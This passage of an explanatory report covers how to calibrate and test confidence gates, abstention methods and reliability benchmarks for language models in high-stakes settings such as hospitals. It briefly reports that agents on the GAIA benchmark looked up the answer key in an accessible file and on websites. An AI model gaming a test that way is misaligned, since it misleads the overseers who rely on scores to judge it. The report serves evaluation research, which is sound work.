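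All of these guarantees apply to averages over many similar cases. Accepted answers that scored just above the threshold, or that concern a particular group of patients, may be much more likely to be wrong than the average accepted answer. Suppose 70 of the 700 accepted answers in the hospital's calibration set concerned dialysis patients, and 10 of those were wrong, compared with 11 of the other 630. The overall error rate is still 3%, but it is 14% for dialysis patients and 1.7% for everyone else.

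To get a guarantee for dialysis patients, the hospital would have to calibrate separately on their cases. Even with no errors, it would need at least 59 accepted cases for a 5% target, and more if it wanted guarantees for several groups to hold at the same time. The hospital may never see enough cases of a rare condition, so the safest choice for those patients may be to send every summary to a reviewer. Zollo and colleagues also bound the average harm among the worst-off share of users and the differences between groups. These bounds can reveal problems that don't show up in an overall average.

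### How tuning and changing cases void the guarantee

The upper bound is valid only if the calibration cases were not used to develop the system the hospital is testing. Suppose engineers write 20 prompts, all slightly worse than the target allows, and test each at 95% confidence. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one prompt would pass by luck would be as high as 64%. Results on the same cases are usually correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

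The hospital can correct for this by including all 20 prompts in the calculation, as Learn then Test does, provided it wrote them before seeing the calibration results. Correction is harder when an engineer reads the errors, rewrites the prompt to fix them and tests again on the same cases. The new prompt may work well on those cases only because the engineer wrote it for them. Qualification avoids this problem by using cases that nobody has tuned on.

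The guarantee also requires future cases to resemble the calibration cases. Technically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that if the two sets were shuffled together, nothing about the cases would reveal which set they came from. A new model version breaks this condition, and a new type of patient or a different style of note-taking can too. Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to cases that differ from the calibration set, but a hospital has to notice the difference before it can correct for it.

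Suppose 80% of the accepted cases during calibration were routine, with a 1% error rate, and 20% were complicated, with an 11% error rate. The average error rate was 3%. In winter, half of the accepted cases are complicated. The error rate for each type is unchanged, but the average rises to 6%, above the 5% limit.

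## Controlled tests of confidence scores and gates

Guarantees for confidence gates depend on assumptions, for example that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Researchers can test a guarantee by setting up conditions in which every assumption holds and checking that the error rate stays within its limit. They can also break one assumption on purpose and measure how far the error rate exceeds that limit. The results depend partly on where the confidence score comes from.

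### Four kinds of confidence score

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to state one with its answer. This works even with commercial models that return only text, but the stated scores are often far too high. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. The calibration error of the stated scores was 17 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 53 points for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

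Software can also calculate a score from token probabilities. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens, one at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and those that are available can be extreme. In *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026), two models predicted whether a price would go up or down. Their scores clustered around 0.97, although the models were right only about half the time. Rescaling the scores cut the calibration error from 47 points to 3 or 4 but left their order unchanged, so they still barely separated right predictions from wrong ones and were no more useful for gating.

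Semantic entropy is a score based on how much repeated answers agree in meaning, regardless of their exact wording. The software runs the same question several times, groups answers with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. This requires several runs per question, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that repeated answers to one prompt can share reasoning paths and failure modes. Matching answers are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

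Engineers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that learns from answers already marked right or wrong. A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs marked answers and has to be refitted whenever someone retrains the model. It may also miss kinds of error that were rare in its training examples.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these scores on three open models and three sets of factual questions. Semantic entropy, probes and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true all ranked answers better than average token probability did. Probes were the most consistent, though semantic entropy was better in some settings.

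### Populations with known errors

Wang and colleagues invented a population of cases to show that an existing threshold method can miss its 20% target. The population has four bands of cases, and uncertainty scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with low scores meaning high confidence.

| Uncertainty score | Share of cases | Answers in this band | Error rate if the gate accepts everything up to the end of the band |
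|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 10% | All right | 0% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 10% | All wrong | 50% |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 40% | All right | 16.7% |
| 0.60 to 1 | 40% | All wrong | 50% |

The existing method can produce a threshold that is too loose because the error rate rises, falls and rises again as the gate loosens. Wang and colleagues calculated the method's true error rate exactly, as 20.8%, by going through all 3,276 ways the 25 calibration cases can fall into the four bands. They chose this example after examining 33 combinations of population and sample size, so the result proves that the method can fail but not that it often does.

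They then tested their own method on a different invented population. They drew 200 independent datasets, each with 3,000 cases to establish a safety margin. The method found a margin in 199 of them and never overstated it. For each of the 199, they repeated the final calibration 500 times, and the average error rate stayed within the target. By the rule of three, the true rate of overstatement could still be as high as 1.5%, even with none in 200 trials.

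Wang and colleagues note that their guarantee comes from the theorem, and that the clean simulations only confirm that it behaves as expected on the populations they tried. The older method failed in the first population but also stayed within the target on average in the second, so a supplier who simulated only the second could easily have concluded that it was safe.

The new method was very cautious on real models. With a 20% error target on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it accepted 77.5% of answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with an error rate of 7.8%. Learn then Test used the same number of labeled cases and accepted 99.9%, with an error rate of 16.0%, which was also within the target. Learn then Test accepted more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons, which gives a hospital that calibrates once another reason to prefer it.

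The experiments also show that when a model is often wrong, a method can accept few of its answers even if the confidence scores rank them well. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B had similar AUROCs on CommonsenseQA (0.83) and TriviaQA (0.82), but its accuracy was 80% on CommonsenseQA and 45% on TriviaQA. With the same 20% target, the new method accepted 67% of its CommonsenseQA answers and 0.4% of its TriviaQA answers.

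In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the 32B model the questions on which the gate had rejected the 7B model's answers. The guarantee covers only the accepted answers, which had an error rate of 8.0%. The whole system was wrong on 16.1% of questions, about the same as the 32B model alone. The 32B model must have been wrong on about a third of the questions it received, twice its usual rate, because the gate sent it the hard ones. A gate may also send the hard questions to human reviewers.

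*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) illustrates how much results can vary between calibrations when a guarantee holds only on average. Researchers split a pool of reasoning problems into calibration and test sets 5,000 times, and the error rates exceeded both of the study's targets in 37% of the splits. In a related analysis with 500 calibration cases and a target of 6.5%, the error rate averaged 6.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. An organization that calibrated once could easily see an error rate of 7.6% without any fault in the method.

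### Training models to abstain

Instead of putting a gate around a model, developers can train the model itself to say "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues asked why such training lowers error rates. They compared methods at the same coverage and split the error rate among answered questions into separate effects:

error rate = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is the coverage. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong.

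Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A gate withholds 300 of its answers, 250 of them wrong. That leaves 150 errors in 700 answers, an error rate of 21.4%. If training also corrects a net 35 of those 700 answers, 115 errors remain and the rate falls to 16.4%.

The real results were close to this example. D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers and penalizes errors. It was 84.6% for a gate using semantic entropy on the untrained model, but only 59.5% for one using token probabilities. TruthRL also had a net gain in correct answers, with A averaging 5.1%. It was no better than a good gate at choosing what to withhold, so its advantage came mainly from answering more questions correctly.

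Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a probe-based gate. The error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at matched coverage, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. The advantage over TruthRL came from one reasoning model, and the gate was slightly worse on the other two models. But users can adjust a gate's coverage simply by moving its threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

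Training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, so an organization should recalibrate its gate after any retraining. The models in this study were small, and even the best combination was wrong on about a quarter of the questions it answered. The comparison is useful for choosing a method, but these systems would be far too unreliable for a hospital.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. Models fine-tuned only on "attempt" or "pass" labels kept on average 34% of their mathematics performance and 20% of their science performance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions preserved performance in both subjects.

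The study also shows that an overall attempt rate can hide poor decisions. One fine-tuned model chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a question were right. It would have done better by attempting every question. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%. On a measure of decision quality where 1 is perfect, the model trained this way scored 0.80, against 0.78 for agreement across five complete answers. Since the two scores are close, the main benefit of deciding before answering may be the saving in computation.

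### Rewards written into the prompt

Zong and colleagues tried to encourage abstention without any training. Their prompt assigned 1 point to a correct answer, −1 to a wrong one and 0.4 to "I don't know". They also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they made the model guess anyway to check whether it would have been wrong.

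The prompt cut GPT-5 mini's coverage on PopQA from 97% to 56%, and the error rate among its answers from 53% to 36%. The model declined to answer 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. A threshold on its stated confidence did slightly better at the same coverage, with an error rate of 32%. The prompt did better than the threshold on the other two models, by less than a percentage point on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by almost six on Llama 3 8B. Simply inviting the models to say "I don't know" had less predictable results, and Llama then answered only 0.2% of questions.

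The models didn't choose between answering and abstaining in the way that would maximize their score. In a version without the principles, 41.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong when the penalty for an error was 1 point, and 42.5% were wrong when it was 100 points. At the higher penalty, the model should answer only when it is at least 99.4% sure. When Zong and colleagues offered 40 points for abstaining, the best strategy was never to answer, but the model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

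*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) helps explain this behavior. As the announced penalties rose, the models' stated confidence stayed stable and ranked answers about as well as before, but the models did not abstain accordingly. Because the score remained usable, an organization with real consequences to balance should build them into a threshold that ordinary software applies to the score, instead of describing them in a prompt.

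### A proof attached to each answer

A more ambitious proposal, from *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), is to attach a "Universal Assurance Card" to every answer in high-stakes use. The card would show one of four verdicts (certified, partial, residue or abstain) and details of the evidence, calibration and scope. "Residue" means that the system has removed the claims it couldn't certify and kept the rest. The checks behind the card use Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

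The formal work is well ahead of the testing.

| Part | Formal status | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking answers that the evidence contradicts | Proved, given the labels on each claim | Caught every planted contradiction, with 6.4% false blocks |
| Checking that a change of meaning affects a search more than a rewording does | Proved, given correct examples of each | The condition held for 20–30% of short queries and 98–100% of long passages |
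| Blocking unsafe actions by an agent | Proved, given the safety rules | Blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions |
| Limiting how disturbances grow through a whole pipeline | Proved for two stages, only specified for more | None |
| The assurance card | Only specified | None |

In the first check, one model splits an answer into separate claims, and another labels each claim as supported or contradicted by the retrieved documents. The proof guarantees that the system blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight. It doesn't cover the accuracy of those labels, so if the labeling model wrongly marks a dangerous dose as supported, the system can still release the answer without violating the guarantee. Koomullil acknowledges this limit and lists five such judgements that mathematics can't replace. Each needs its own evaluation.

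The gap is clearest in the check on agents. Its proof relies on no unproved axioms, yet a third of the planted unsafe actions got past it because the written rules didn't cover them. It fell short of the 95% target Koomullil had set, but did much better than a simple list of forbidden commands, which blocked 28%. It wrongly blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions.

The perfect result on contradictions also warrants caution, because Koomullil revised the hypotheses before the final run, in which all six passed. The tests used public questions and an artificial file system, and the two completed example cards contain invented numbers. The card is a sensible format for recording evidence, but nobody has yet shown that answers marked "certified" are right more often than those an ordinary gate accepts.

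### Changing the conditions after calibration

A supplier can break a guarantee without changing the model or the questions. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two common settings after calibration: temperature, which controls how strongly the model's probabilities favor its top choices, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

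One study tested a method that returns a list of possible answers, which should include the right one at least 90% of the time. The study covered eight small models, four benchmarks and 12 combinations of settings. For MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the models were always used at a low temperature and low precision. The list included the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration used those same settings, but 63.9% on average when it used different ones, with a low of 50.8%.

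A confidence gate can fail for the same reason. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the probability becomes 0.94. A gate with a threshold of 0.93 would now accept an answer that it used to send to a reviewer, although the model received no new information.

The size of the effect varied widely, and some mismatches made the lists more cautious than necessary, so no single correction would work everywhere. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every likely combination of settings and using the most cautious threshold, which makes the lists longer. A hospital would usually find it simpler to fix the settings in the supplier's contract and recalibrate whenever they change.

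Changing the prompt can also break a gate's error guarantee. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, calibrated gates to allow at most 10% errors among accepted answers. They found that recalibrating could restore this guarantee after a prompt change. An engineer who expects a new prompt to be an improvement might see no need to test the gate again.

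They also changed the mix of easy and hard questions. A single threshold then exceeded the 10% limit within question groups in up to 47% of trials. Their remedy sets separate thresholds for groups and subgroups and corrects for the number of thresholds. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this method had no violations in 500 trials with the two stronger models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, the same models either abstained completely or still slightly exceeded the limit for some group.

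The proof is also weaker for the practical version of this remedy, which calibrates several thresholds on the same cases to save data. Salem and colleagues add an allowance to the error limit to cover this reuse. The allowance averaged less than 1 percentage point but reached about 34 points in the worst case on the small ARC set, which would make a 10% limit almost meaningless.

Calibration cases can also be unrepresentative from the start. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives the example of benchmark questions chosen for their difficulty. If the hospital knows how common each kind of case is in use, it can correct a mild mismatch by reweighting the cases. Reweighting can't protect against someone who studies the calibration cases and writes requests to defeat the gate.

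In all these experiments, the researchers chose what to change and by how much. The results can show a hospital that a change of settings may invalidate a guarantee, but not how often its supplier will make such a change or how much its mix of patients will change.

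## Large benchmarks and where they part from controlled tests

Benchmarks are less controlled than experiments, but they cover a wider variety of tasks. Running every model on the same tasks can reveal failures that no experimenter would have thought to test for. Developers also cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model is ready for use, which is much harder to show than that it fails at a particular task.

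### The Princeton reliability metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used twelve measures, divided into four groups, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, involve the same actions, follow the same order and use similar resources |
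| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence score and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that states a confidence of 0.9 and then fails has a squared gap of 0.81. The researchers subtract the average from 1, so that a higher score is better on all twelve measures.

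The 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which agents handle airline customers' refunds and bookings. The researchers ran each task five times. They also tried five rewordings of each task, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

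For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1, while one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores. The researchers report safety separately because averaging could hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

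Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the latest results. The newest models it tracks include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 7 points | 0.75 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 20 points | 0.54 |
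| Least consistent outcomes | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 26 points | 0.64 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 64 points | 0.57 |

The most reliable agent is 58 percentage points more accurate than the least accurate one, but its reliability score is only 0.18 higher. This comparison exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the least accurate agent was already closer to a perfect score on reliability than on accuracy. The most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller for accuracy and 58% smaller for reliability. Accuracy and reliability are also strongly correlated across the 15 agents, at about 0.92. The evidence for a lag is stronger on GAIA alone, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

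The most worrying result for confidence-based gating is that the most accurate agent's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures (AUROC 0.54). A gate that used this confidence would let through almost as many errors as one that picked cases at random. The agent would even have had a better Brier score if it had stated 0.80 every time (0.84 instead of 0.81, where higher is better).

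Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably while discrimination has improved little. Rising accuracy could explain much of this difference. An agent that always stated 85% confidence would have a calibration error of 68 points at 16.7% accuracy and only 5 points at 80%, but its scores would be useless for finding errors in both cases. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) documents the same problem in comparisons between models. When researchers controlled for accuracy, for example by comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the model that had seemed better calibrated was often worse.

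The study needed corrections. The original formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task where the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% for the draft. The corrected range is 55% to 87%, though newer models account for some of the increase. Princeton's *Methodology* page still gives the old formula.

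The researchers also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in several ways. One file the agents could open contained the correct answer, and many agents went straight to websites with copies of the answer key. Some of the accuracy measured before the researchers blocked this access may have come from looking up answers.

In their article on the draft, the Princeton researchers also consider whether they are wrong about the importance of reliability. Reliability might not matter once accuracy is high enough, but they think unsupervised high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They also doubt a straight-line projection that agents will reach perfect reliability in three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last.

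Neither benchmark is large enough to test for a 99.9% success rate. By the rule of three, an agent that passed all 26 τ-bench tasks could still fail on up to 11% of similar tasks, and one that passed all 165 GAIA tasks could still fail on up to 1.8%. Running each task five times doesn't help much, because it adds no new tasks.

### What remained after researchers removed bad labels

Developers usually stop using a benchmark once models score 90% to 95%, assuming that most of the remaining errors come from bad questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers in the key and removed badly written questions, such as a problem in which ten cattle stalls became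 twenty halfway through, which left exactly 3,000 questions.

| Benchmark | Average errors per model before | After | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The assumption was largely right for SVAMP and wrong for Winograd WSC. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, failed to identify "it" as the coffee. OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting performed best overall, making 13 errors on 2,752 text questions.

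Those were the leading models of January 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but bad labels are still a problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Removing the flawed tasks raised accuracy and noticeably improved calibration, since agents had been penalized for confidence in correct answers.

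Benchmark developers have also started to revise their questions. The page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which originally had 2,500, and a version of Terminal-Bench with repaired instructions and environments.

The cleaning method used by Vendrow and colleagues misses a wrong label if every model gives that same wrong answer. It also removes ambiguous questions, but hospitals can't discard ambiguous patient notes. A model that answered all 3,000 cleaned questions correctly would support a claim of at most one error in 1,000, but only for clear questions in the same mix.

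### Calibration and abstention in newer models

Most benchmarks count only right answers. Guessing at random on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model that is unsure does better to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that this scoring reinforces overconfidence when developers train their models, and introduces a benchmark of factual questions that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

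Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview once led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a net score of 33, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later led with 44. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though version 1.1 of the benchmark lowered most models' scores by removing easy questions. Memorization of the published questions probably explains little of this rise, because the average model's scores on public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points.

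Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave roughly 9% not fully answered. Its selective risk, the share of answered questions it gets wrong, is about 13%, which is far too high for many serious uses.

Whether this performance is good depends on how much harm an error does. AA-Omniscience treats one wrong answer as canceling one right answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In the earlier hospital example with imperfect reviewers, the break-even chance was 93%, which means one error cancels about 13 right answers. With errors weighted that way, Fable 5.2 would score about −80, while a model that refused every question would score 0. A confidence gate might improve on this by withholding doubtful answers, but we can't tell from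 the net score how well such a gate would work.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right. It is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and about 57% for Fable 5.2, judging by the scores above. A low rate doesn't mean a model's answers are usually right. The very small LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, 8%. If a model with that rate got only 5% of questions right, it would answer 7.6% wrongly, so most of its answers would be errors.

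Calibration results for the newest models are harder to find. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 slightly older models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Three groups of questions covered mental simulation of physical scenes, precise arithmetic and word-for-word recall of books. Questions in a fourth group were meant to be unanswerable, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day.

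A lower Brier score is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so new models aren't necessarily well calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration conflict, because the top two models' Brier scores were equal to three decimal places.

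These scores also look better than the ones for agents. On the same scale, no agent in the Princeton tracker did better than about 0.16, and the models in that study included Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some hard questions in ConfidenceBench are easy to spot. A model can tell from the wording of a question about a kiosk that any answer would be a guess, whereas an agent that has issued the wrong refund may have no sign of the error.

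Kalai and colleagues proposed discouraging guessing by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer scores one point, a wrong answer scores zero, and abstaining scores a fixed fraction of a point, called the threshold. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the idea on 12 versions of small open models with 1,000 factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, every version scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

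Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should then have increased the rate further, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models had responded to the option to reply "I abstain" and hardly at all to the threshold. Larger models may do better. Four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they too scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

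Moon also tried enforcing the threshold in separate software, an approach that earlier experiments with penalties in prompts had supported. The software rescaled each model's estimate that its answer was true and compared it with the threshold, so a higher threshold could never lead to more answers. But the rescaling still needs to be calibrated on questions like those it will be used on. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, it did worse at 75% than simply adding the "I abstain" line.

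### Benchmarks as grounds for deployment

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 benchmarks as possible evidence for real decisions. It lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, and 196 precautions. It then gives each benchmark a score, called BenchRisk, based on how much risk the benchmark's authors had reduced.

Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can tune a model until it scores well. McGregor and colleagues gave this failure a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts access, which the reviewers judged to lower the likelihood by 70%. The risk (severity times likelihood) falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate gains 0.56 points. The reviewers then convert each benchmark's total to a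 scale of 0 to 100.

The weakest area was longevity, meaning how long a score remains informative. Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less, mostly because their questions were public and developers could train on them. Publishing questions is good scientific practice because it lets others repeat the work, but it makes the benchmark less useful to a buyer a year later. Sixteen benchmarks also had no safeguard against defining their task more broadly than their questions could cover. This matters more to a hospital, because a score for "medical reasoning" may come from a test with no discharge summaries.

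BenchRisk's numbers come from expert judgment, so multiplying them gives a result that looks precise even though the inputs are rough, as with risk matrices. When five reviewers scored the same benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. AILuminate ranked first with an average score of 74, and one of its authors also worked on BenchRisk. BenchRisk's list of failures is probably more useful than its ranking of benchmarks.

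A benchmark can also hide a failure by specifying what the system should predict, which someone has to decide first in real work. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests whether language models make this choice well when they write code for risk prediction.

One setting is a child-welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports to investigate. They need to know the risk to a child if nobody steps in. Past records include children who did better because they received help, so a program trained on all of them may rate similar children as low-risk and steer help away from them. One remedy is to train the program only on cases without an intervention, provided the records contain the factors that influenced the original decisions.

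Zhang and Coston collected 9,240 responses from 11 models. The table shows how often the code estimated the right risk.

| Setting | Older models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | Newer models, with a description of how decisions affect outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 99% |

The newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, usually wrote incorrect code in two of the three settings unless the prompt described the problem. They did best on the employment data, which come from a well-known study, so their training data may have included similar analyses. An ordinary accuracy test would not catch the mistake, because a program can predict past outcomes very well and still estimate the wrong risk.

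When the newer models were given no guidance on the child-welfare task, 57% of their responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but didn't fix it in the code. Most of these responses included an explicit warning that the code didn't estimate the risk without intervention, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake.

Asking the model for its confidence was a poor substitute for reading the code. In a follow-up with the older models, Zhang and Coston asked about confidence in the same code in two formats, as a percentage and as a choice from a list. In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model answered "not applicable" to the percentage question but chose a confidence level from the list. The two questions were also worded slightly differently, so the answer format may not be the only cause.

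### The two kinds of evidence side by side

| | Controlled analytical validation | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the cases | The tester, to isolate one cause | The benchmark's authors, usually without a particular deployment in mind |
| How the truth is known | The tester builds it into the cases or calculates it | People write an answer key, which may contain errors |
| How many cases there are | As many as the tester can generate | A fixed number, from 26 in the cleaned τ-bench to 12,000 in MMLU-Pro |
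| What conclusion follows | Whether a method works, or why a failure happens, under the chosen conditions | How models compare on that mix of tasks |

A method can be sound in a controlled test and still perform poorly on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues' threshold method met its error target in simulations, but with a small Qwen model it accepted only 0.4% of answers on TriviaQA, compared with 67% on CommonsenseQA. This doesn't break the method's guarantee, which doesn't cover how many answers it accepts. But a gate that sends 996 of 1,000 cases to reviewers has little practical use. The simulations didn't reveal this problem because the researchers had chosen how often the simulated model would be right.

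Confidence scores vary widely in quality, even on one benchmark. On TriviaQA, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.72 for eight standard scoring methods, compared with 0.82 for the Qwen model's score. An organization can't assume that a score will rank its own model's answers as well as it ranked another model's.

Controlled tests can also explain benchmark results and reveal severe weaknesses that an average almost completely hides. While reading wrong answers to the cleaned questions, Vendrow and colleagues noticed that some models named the first of two events when the question asked which happened second. They wrote a program to generate more questions of this form, and three models failed on over 85% of them. One was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose average error rate across the cleaned text benchmarks was only 4.2%.

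They traced another error in the same way. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up division results that were already whole numbers. It correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then answered 738. On generated problems whose answers were prime numbers, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

The best argument for benchmarks is that they reveal errors like these two, which nobody would have designed a test for without first seeing them. A controlled test can only examine causes that somebody already suspects. Benchmark tasks that were never intended as safety tests have also produced some important unplanned results, such as agents searching for GAIA's answer key.

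Controlled tests can show when a benchmark score has risen for the wrong reason. Moon's models abstained far more often after one change to the prompt, but only a separate change to the threshold showed that they were ignoring the threshold. An organization that saw only the first result might have relied on a stated threshold to limit errors.

Researchers can combine large benchmarks with controlled tests by changing one thing at a time within a benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions and made tools fail. Most agents handled the tool failures well, but some lost much more accuracy when only the wording changed. An ordinary benchmark run would not have shown this difference, and few testers would have predicted it.

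Even when a failure is well explained, its effect on a particular deployment is unknown until someone counts how often the cases that trigger it occur there. For example, if a model fails on 85% of questions about which event came second, those failures add 1.7 percentage points to the model's error rate at a hospital where such questions make up 2% of cases, and 17 points where they make up 20%.

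## Qualifying a system on held-out cases from real work

An organization can find out how a system handles the organization's own mix of cases by running it on a sample that wasn't used for tuning. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), which Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI released in September 2026, is a full procedure for doing this. They tried it on 16 systems, each a language model with the software that lets it work as an agent, using 750 audits of patient records.

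### The audit cases

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies 25 audit scenarios written by clinicians to patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records without names. In the kidney-injury scenario, the agent has to find the patient's normal creatinine level, the time of the scan and the later measurements. It also has to check for existing dialysis and apply a published guideline. It then answers yes, no, "indeterminate" for lack of data, or "indeterminate" for medical ambiguity. A correct "indeterminate" counts as a success.

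The records come from real care, but the audits aren't a sample of any hospital's actual audit work. The tuning and held-out cases also come from the same 25 scenarios, so the test can't show how a system would handle a new kind of question.

A panel of AI models produced the reference verdicts, and clinicians checked only a subset, so a system that makes the same mistakes as the panel gets credit for them.

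### From tuning to a frozen threshold

The main analysis followed five steps, here with a reliability target of 76%:

1. Define success. A run succeeds if its verdict matches the reference verdict.
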